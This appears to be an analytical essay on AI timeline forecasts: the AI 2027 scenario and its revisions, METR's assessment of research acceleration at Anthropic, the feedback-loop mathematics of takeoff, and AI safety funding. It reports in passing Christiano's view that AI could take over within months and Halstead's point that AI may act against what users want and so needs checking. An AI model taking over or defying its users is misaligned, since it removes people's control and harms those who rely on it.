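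When Kokotajlo and Lifland started the first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. By publication in April 2025, it had moved to 2028. They kept 2027 in the title because it was still his most likely year (in a forecast with a long tail of later years, the mode comes before the median) and because, as Alexander admitted in *Introducing AI 2027*, "it would be annoying to change". The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that they saw about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast.

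That is not far from RCP8.5's rank, though Alexander gave a rough probability rather than counting scenarios. Readers also missed the caveat in much the same way. *AI 2027* mentioned the later median in a footnote from the start, but its introduction had no note about it until November 2025, after months of misunderstandings.

Still, 2027 was not an outlandish choice at the time. In April 2025, forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold put the most likely date for AGI, as each platform defined it, around the end of 2027, with medians in 2031. *AI 2027* therefore used about the same most likely date as the two platforms. Lifland's median was also close to theirs, while Kokotajlo's was about three years earlier.

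### Medians for different milestones

The authors have published medians for several milestones, and people often compare a date for one with a date for another. From the least to the most demanding, they are roughly:

| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI |
| Superhuman coder | Similar but somewhat stronger; used in the 2025 forecasts |
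| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; the authors also call this AGI |
| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that its authors had pushed back their forecast for the end of humanity. The project replied in January 2026, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that the newspapers had compared the old most likely year with the new model's output at median settings. The articles also treated the website's default settings as Kokotajlo's, but they were Lifland's. A commenter on the project's blog, who saw a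 delay "from 2027 to 2031", wrote that they now trusted the authors less. Kokotajlo told another commenter there that his own shift was more like 2027 to 2029.

Despite the confusion, the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. If we read a bare year as the middle of that year, as the authors do, these shifts are about two and a half and three and a half years, respectively. Although the reader compared the wrong things, the result was close to the size of Lifland's revision.

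### Later, earlier, and then much earlier

Their medians since *AI 2027* look like this:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI 2028 | Superhuman coder 2030, AGI 2031 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder late 2029, AGI December 2030 | Automated Coder early 2032, AGI January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder mid-2028, AGI about mid-2029 | Automated Coder mid-2030, AGI about mid-2033 |
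| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; Superhuman AI Researcher about the end of 2028 | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

The December 2025 model forecast full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous model. The AI Futures Project said this was largely because the new model assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Lifland's own median forecast for coding automation moved by only about two years, because he had never fully trusted the old model and had already set his date later than the model's.

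Three months after the new forecasting model came out, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again. The forecasts rely partly on METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo now estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5 months, where both had previously used 5.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would need to manage from three years to one, because a new AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The shorter doubling times came mainly from new measurements, while the lower requirement for an Automated Coder was mostly a judgement about what the measurements mean.

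In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of their story's pace. In July they added that 75% looked closer. By August the project's estimate was roughly 70 to 90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were averaged. If progress continued at 75% of the story's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

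This average combines benchmark scores, revenue and spending on data centres with the speed-up that AI gives to software research, so it hides large differences between them. By August, revenue was ahead of the story's forecast, but the research speed-up was far behind it, and a fast takeoff depends more on that speed-up than on revenue. Some of the story's political events had not happened either. China had not merged its AI projects, and the survey used to measure public concern about AI showed no rise.

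In November METR, which had been given access to internal data at Anthropic, estimated that the company was making research progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and give a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

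That is about a year earlier than Kokotajlo's August forecast. Lifland's forecast changed much more. In April he gave even odds of an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, by mid-2030, so his forecast moved at least two and a half years earlier within seven months.

The size of that change is a reason for caution as well as alarm. METR studied one company, and would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would then be anywhere from about 1.2-fold to about 2.5-fold. The low end would be much less surprising. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the team, the model had given less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. A model that gives such a low probability to something that then happens is probably wrong somewhere, and Lifland and colleagues say they have not reached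 strong conclusions about where. Several simpler extrapolations gave them dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the new forecast doesn't depend on that model alone, but those extrapolations all start from much the same recent acceleration.

The December and November revisions both came largely from changed estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do the research alone. The estimate went down in one revision and up in the other.

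### As fast as technically feasible

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it down. The November update likewise assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown" by governments or anyone else.

A forecast like this works as a baseline, much as a no-policy scenario does in climate research. To know what a pause in AI development would achieve, we should compare it with a future in which nobody pauses.

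A forecast that assumes no slowdown is less useful as a prediction of when AI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and also thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date. The chance of arrival by then is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%, so it will probably arrive later, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

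Before August, it was unclear whether the forecasts allowed for a slowdown. The project's supplementary notes implied that they did, but the forecasters had not thought much about the question, and some assumed the opposite. Part of the small change between April and August may therefore come from settling the definition. The term "business as usual" has long had a similar problem of definition.

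The comparison with RCP8.5 is only partly accurate, because RCP8.5 was also near the top of the range of no-policy scenarios. The AI Futures Project intends its dates as central estimates of a future without a slowdown, so they are more like the average no-policy scenario. The story in *AI 2027* was closer to RCP8.5, because its authors thought most futures would be slower.

A condition like this also makes a forecast hard to score. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause, or at least slow down substantially. If it does, and superhuman researchers arrive in 2032, some people will say the warning worked and others will say the forecast was always wrong. Pielke and Smith disagree in the same way about RCP8.5. The best evidence would come from predictions that can be checked before any slowdown starts, such as how much faster AI companies will be working in early 2027.

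### Who else expects what

METR (2025) published the newest survey with probabilities in August 2025, which is already a long time ago in this field. In this pilot, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave it 8%.

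Anthropic's November estimate suggests those numbers are low, because it came more than two years before the survey's deadline and most of the acceleration probably came from AI. It isn't conclusive, because it is an estimate of a twofold acceleration at one company and uses a different measure.

There is other evidence that such groups have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. According to Todd, you would have done quite well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. This is a good reason to give superforecasters less weight on AI than on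 elections or wars. It is weaker evidence about a Superhuman AI Researcher, since a forecaster can be right about 18 months of gradual progress and still be wrong about when AI will replace researchers.

Company leaders have also made the most extreme forecast. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system that matches the best experts in most fields, by early 2027. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave this prediction about a 6% chance in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* It still looks unlikely, since even the AI Futures Project gives such a system only a 35 to 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

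Some individuals have revised their forecasts since then. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind in large part because AI had progressed so quickly in mathematics, so his revision is at least partly independent of METR's report.

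The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects slightly slower progress than the AI Futures Project does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Assuming no slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the shift towards earlier dates is in the right direction, but worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as "a baseline scenario rather than a possibility".

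Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, he gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median or nearest equivalent | Tail or other probability |
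|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, without a slowdown | 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Surprising, not shocking, if nothing close by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years | Best experts in every field matched by 2030 |
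| METR's simpler model | Early 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research | About 2032 | – |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | 20% chance of AI better than any expert before 2029 |
| Experts in METR's survey | August 2025 | Threefold acceleration by 2029 | – | 20% |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | August 2025 | Threefold acceleration by 2029 | – | 8% |

The gap between 2027 and 2040 exaggerates the disagreement, because full automation presumably includes building houses and nursing the sick, which could take many years after AI has overtaken every researcher. For AI that beats human experts, which is closer to a shared milestone, Erdil gives 20% before 2029, while Lifland and colleagues give 35 to 65% before 2028. These probabilities differ by a factor of two or three, and would differ by more if Erdil's didn't cover an extra year. But Erdil does not consider the fast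 forecast negligibly likely, which is how Ritchie and Dowlatabadi saw RCP8.5.

Even people who expect AI soon give some probability to much later dates. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, but only 80% by January 2035. He had lowered both numbers from his model's output because it seemed too confident. He and his colleagues have since moved their forecasts earlier, though METR's report does not rule out an obstacle that nobody has modelled.

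### Extreme or central?

A forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is fast but no longer fringe. Mowshowitz gives it only slightly worse than even odds, and Patel's "couple of years" probably means about 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecast is perhaps a year earlier than the middle of the new forecasts published in November. In the 2025 survey, a forecast like this would have been much earlier than most.

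Kokotajlo's April forecast of an Automated Coder by mid-2028 was aggressive when he made it and now looks close to the middle of the same group. The range for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 is 35% to 65%, and the top of that range is still near the extreme. That outcome would require AI to go from today's abilities to superhuman research, and then to expert level in nearly every field, within about 13 months. The bottom of the range is easier to reconcile with Patel's view.

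Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, Mowshowitz reports. This is a claim about what might happen, so it can't be compared with anyone's median forecast. Headlines often blur this distinction. In the title of the Defense One article *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton 2026), experts say that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which gives the early end of a range but not the middle.

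The middle of this group is not necessarily the middle of informed opinion, because people who publish AI timelines are more likely than other researchers to think that AI is coming soon. Lifland used to correct for this by moving his forecast later, since he thought people in AI safety were selected for short timelines. In 2021 his median for AGI was 2060. By April 2025 he had moved it almost thirty years earlier, so the correction had not made his forecasts more stable.

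The forecasters also rely on one another and on the same evidence. In August Kokotajlo set an important input to his forecast partly by deferring to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In November the AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz were responding to the same report on one company. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters, much as 40 high-emission scenarios were weaker evidence once it turned out that they shared an assumption about coal.

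Forecasts have also shifted before. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on these questions, recalled in January that short timelines had "swept the AI world" in early 2025, but that forecasts then moved out even further than before in the second half of the year. By November 2026 they had shortened again. This latest shift has better evidence behind it, because METR could look at a leading company's internal data. But a funder who based a five-year budget on the consensus forecast would have chosen a quite different date depending on whether they set it in early 2025, late 2025 or November 2026.

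## Could fast-takeoff forecasts rest on an assumption that fails, as coal did?

RCP8.5 needed far more coal than companies could mine at a profit, because it relied on a supply curve that nobody had tested on coal. A fast AI forecast might also depend on one weak number. We can check by changing the inputs one at a time and seeing how much the result changes. Timelines and takeoff speed depend on different inputs, so a forecaster could be right about one and wrong about the other.

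### Extrapolating coding uplift

Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has given most weight to coding uplift in estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it, so an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. The project's simplest model assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate until AI can do all the coding.

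Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20 for the Automated Coder. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

- doublings needed = log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25
- time needed = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Starting from August 2026, that leads to May 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

| Inputs | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
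| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 40 | 5.3 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 and doubling time of 8 months | 6.6 | 53 | About the end of 2030 |

The threshold is a guess, but doubling it delays the Automated Coder by only about five months. A lower present uplift or a slower doubling time adds about a year, and the two together add more than two and a half years. As long as the trend continues, no single number in the model matters as much as coal did in RCP8.5. But if uplift levelled off at 5, because AI never learned to do some essential part of the work, the Automated Coder would never arrive.

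Present uplift is hard to measure. METR's experiments with software developers produced estimates between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR (2026) thinks these are probably too low. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour and could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

Surveys give much higher figures. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. They may well have overestimated it, and METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Kokotajlo's figure of 2, which lies between the experimental and survey results, is a sensible estimate rather than a measurement.

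Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to infer uplift from output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but under standard economic assumptions, Kwa calculated that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, but AI may write longer programs to do the same work. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

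The doubling time also comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, one of the models in that period, was well ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who expected slower growth.

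If employees always exaggerate the part above 1 by the same proportion, the estimated doubling time is still correct. But they may have grown more enthusiastic as the AI improved, and so exaggerated more, in which case the true doubling time is longer.

### titotal's critique

The model published with *AI 2027* had a weaker foundation. It extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, and gave a large part of its weight to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out what this implies. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together, however many there are, fit into a fixed period:

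4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. When one reader changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal also objected that the forecasters gave the 10% no range of uncertainty and little justification, and chose a curve that fit past data poorly.

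Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues accepted some of this and paid titotal $500. Correcting the mistakes titotal had found made the model's median about nine months later. With further fixes, some from another critic, the median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. They said a bug had caused much of the model's poor match with past data.

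They still defended the curve's accelerating shape. AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such AI ever exists, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. They also argued that someone who can manage a 1,000-year project needs few new skills to manage a 2,000-year one, while going from a one-minute project to a two-minute one may take many. They concluded that they should have given the accelerating curve more weight.

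This is a good argument that growth eventually speeds up, but it does not show that growth had already begun to speed up in 2025, or that 10% is the right rate. Titotal was right on that point, and the assumption resembles the one about coal because it largely determined the result and had little evidence behind it.

Yet the forecast depended less on its model than RCP8.5 did on its coal supply curve. Kokotajlo has said the 2027 date came from his own judgement and a crude early version of the modelling. Lifland told AXRP that the later timeline and takeoff forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. An error in the model therefore does not refute the story, but the model also supported it less than the equations made it seem.

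The project has since put less weight on time horizons, partly because people strongly disagree about how much the curve should accelerate, and different answers can give very different dates. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that in August, coding uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him about the same date. But the same person chose the inputs for each method, and the team admitted it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

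### AI that improves AI

For a fast takeoff, AI has to improve AI software, and the better AI has to make further improvements sooner than its predecessor could. An Automated Coder alone would not be enough. "Software" here means everything that gets a company more ability from the same computing power, such as better algorithms and training methods. Better software allows more research, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

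The number r describes which effect is stronger. It is how many times the software level doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does the research, so that research effort grows in step with the software level, and the company's computing power stays the same. Each time software doubles, the company does twice as much research per month. But the next doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last:

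- r = 1.2: 2^(1/1.2) ≈ 1.78 times as much research, at twice the speed, takes 1.78 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.89 times as long
- r = 0.8: 2^(1/0.8) ≈ 2.38 times as much research, at twice the speed, takes 2.38 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.19 times as long

So each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last at r = 1.2, and about 19% more at r = 0.8. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. If the first takes six months, the rest go like this:

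| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 20 months |

At r = 1.2 progress accelerates, but ten doublings still take three years. The starting speed also matters. If AI does research so quickly that the first doubling takes two months, ten doublings take about a year at r = 1.2 and four years at r = 0.8.

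The value of r is very uncertain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought, uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If we spread the probability evenly over that range on a log scale, there is about a 40% chance that r is below 1 and the loop slows down. Even if r starts above 1, it may fall as researchers use up the best ideas, so a takeoff could begin quickly and then fade.

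### Does computing power stop the loop?

The calculation assumes that doubling research effort doubles research output, even though the company has no more chips. But researchers have to test their ideas, and large experiments need a lot of computing power. If a company had a million AI systems doing research, most of them could end up waiting for computers to run their experiments.

Suppose a research project takes one day of thinking and coding and one day of waiting for an experiment. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project takes 1.1 days instead of two, so research is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI made the thinking and coding instant, the project would still take a day, so research could be at most twice as fast.

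Economists often use a more flexible formula, called Cobb-Douglas, in which plenty of one input can partly make up for a lack of the other. If labour and computing power are equally important, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour:

| Labour speed-up from AI | Research speed with fixed waiting time | Research speed under Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
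| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 times | 100 times |

People who expect the loop to continue say the waiting time is not fixed. Good researchers choose more promising experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small tests. Very capable AI could do all of this better than people. More efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips.

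Sceptics reply that some improvements work in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them near full size. As the largest models grow, the same chips allow fewer of these tests each year. A company can shift computing power from its customers to its researchers, but only once.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this in 2025 with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, labour could easily replace computing power. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour could hardly replace it at all. The historical record is therefore compatible with both sides, and it contains no case in which labour grew tenfold while computing power stayed the same.

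### Training time, chips, electricity, money and data

Other limits could slow AI down before or during a takeoff. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), the research group Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run several of these limits would allow by 2030. Its figures are old for this field, but they cover chips, electricity and data on the same basis.

| Limit | Estimate | Likely effect |
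|---|---|---|
| Training time | Weeks or months for a large model | Makes a takeoff within weeks unlikely |
| Chips | Enough for one run to use the equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s in 2030 | Slows progress before takeoff |
| Electricity | 1 to 5 gigawatts at one site, or 2 to 45 spread over several | Slows progress before takeoff |
| Money | About $800 billion of computing commitments at Anthropic, against $131 billion on hand | Progress slows if revenue or investment falls short |
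| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of words) | Uncertain, because AI can produce some of its own data |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity and chips would be the tightest limits. This is consistent with the fast timelines.

These physical limits would not necessarily stop a software takeoff that lasts a year, because it would not need many more chips. It would need the existing chips to be enough for its experiments, which is disputed. A takeoff lasting many years would depend much more on factories and power stations, though AI might by then be helping to build them.

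Training time is harder to avoid. If a company needs three months to train a new model, it can complete the full cycle only four times a year, however quickly its AI generates ideas. The AI Futures Project left this delay out of its model until August 2026, and including it made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also allowed for steps nobody had thought of by giving a 25% chance that the takeoff could not happen in under six months.

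The $800 billion figure comes from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), an analysis of the company's application to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has to get most of that money from future customers or investors, and so far revenue has grown fast enough to make this credible. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in the first part of 2026.

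Growth like that can't last long. A company with $100 billion in revenue that grew eightfold a year would have $6.4 trillion two years later, around a twentieth of the world economy. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown and assumes fivefold to sevenfold annual growth for the leading company.

Lifland guesses that modeling data properly would make timelines slightly longer. Halstead suggests trust as a different limit. If AI writes excellent code but misjudges evidence or does something other than what its users want, people have to keep checking its work, and uplift may not keep growing at its present rate.

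### What METR found at Anthropic

The newest direct evidence about the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which prompted many of the earlier dates that forecasters published in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

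The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

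According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the benchmarks are mostly tasks with clear answers, on which AI may improve most easily.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers go faster. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for thinking that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump in ability in 2026 rather than a lasting change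 of pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change look much more likely. The distinction matters because a single good idea could produce a jump, while a feedback loop should keep raising the pace.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has several steps:

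- More computing power used to provide part of the progress, and better algorithms the rest. If each provided half, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total.
- Under Cobb-Douglas, with labour and computing power equally important, this takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about 10.

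Anthropic's employees informally report an uplift of about 12, which matches the calculation well. But the result is very sensitive to the starting point. If the true acceleration is 1.4-fold and AI caused 80% of it, AI has sped up progress about 1.3-fold. Algorithms then have to improve only 1.6 times as fast, which takes 1.6² ≈ 2.6 times as much labour. That is close to the uplift of 2 that Kokotajlo assumed for coding in August.

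The assessment also bears on the dispute about computing power. In the example with one day of thinking and one of waiting, research can at most double in speed, so a threefold improvement in algorithms would be impossible. If METR's central estimate of a threefold improvement is right, fixed waiting time took up at most a third of the old research time. If the improvement was 1.6 times, waiting could have taken up to about 60%. The evidence therefore counts against the tightest version of the bottleneck, but it can't show what happens when research has to go five or ten times as fast.

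### Anthropic's own threshold

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an investor filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold is two years of ordinary progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. Anthropic can meet it by either observing that pace or expecting it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based its decision on expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

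The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and Anthropic has not published the evidence needed to judge it. Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them. A day earlier, the company wrote that it did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

Anthropic's earlier public estimate may have been too low. In August it reported an acceleration of less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished version of the Risk Report. Still, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by that date.

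Anthropic also has commercial reasons to describe AI as speeding up its research. Mowshowitz calls this loop the core of its business plan, and the company was preparing to sell shares. But the claim also invites regulation, and false statements in such a filing carry legal penalties. The claim is some evidence that people with the private data expect a faster pace, but it doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate.

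### Which assumptions can we check by 2028?

Nobody can observe coal use in 2100 for another 74 years, but the assumptions behind fast AI timelines lead to predictions that can be checked much sooner. In the uplift model, Kokotajlo's inputs imply a coding uplift of about 6.3 in August 2027. With a doubling time of 8 months it would be 3.8, and with a starting uplift of 1.2 it would be 2.1.

These numbers are far enough apart that a rough measurement could distinguish them, but it would have to be better than today's surveys. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. In September, Anthropic set out metrics for monitoring the speed of AI development (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). If several companies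 regularly published comparable figures, outsiders would no longer have to rely on one company's partly secret data.

By the end of 2027 it should also be clearer whether the acceleration at Anthropic was a jump or the start of a trend. If Anthropic's progress keeps accelerating while its computing power grows at the usual rate, that would be evidence for the feedback loop. If its researchers report ever larger speed-ups but the models improve no faster, experiments are probably limiting progress. Spending on data centres and the companies' revenue are easier to track, and a sharp fall in either would be a reason to move the forecast dates later.

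r is much harder to check in advance. Its value matters most once AI does nearly all the research, and until then forecasters have to estimate it from work that people did or directed. At r = 1.2, with a first doubling of six months, the fourth doubling takes about four months, compared with ten months at r = 0.8. The difference would be obvious, but the company would already be more than a year into its takeoff. A safety plan that waits for that measurement could be too late if r turns out to be high.

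## Do AI safety funders plan from the fastest forecasts?

Funders have to choose grants now, although they won't know until 2028 whether the fast forecasts were right. Their choices give some idea of the future they assume. But a funder can plan from a forecast in four ways. It can believe the forecast's date, require projects to produce results before that date, spend all its money before then, or use the forecast in public messages.

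A funder can expect powerful AI by an early date, budget for that date, or talk about it publicly without doing the other two. Suppose a foundation gives powerful AI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. It thinks a later date is more likely, but it may still reserve a quarter of its budget for projects that would finish in time. It may also mention 2027 in every speech while keeping enough money to last fifty years. Similarly, many climate researchers ran RCP8.5 because it gave a clear signal, without expecting it to happen.

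### Where the money comes from

More than half of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, gives best guesses for the largest private funders and some smaller ones:

| Funder | What it is | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
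|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation with a dozen causes | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Channel for the investor Jaan Tallinn's giving | $35 million | $30 million |
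| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10 million | $20 million |

With the smaller funders included, the figures add up to about $550 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. They leave out the UK AI Security Institute's alignment funding, and some are rough. Longview's 2026 figure, for example, assumes the second half of the year will match the first.

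Coefficient Giving's own totals cover a slightly different set of grants. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (about September 2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

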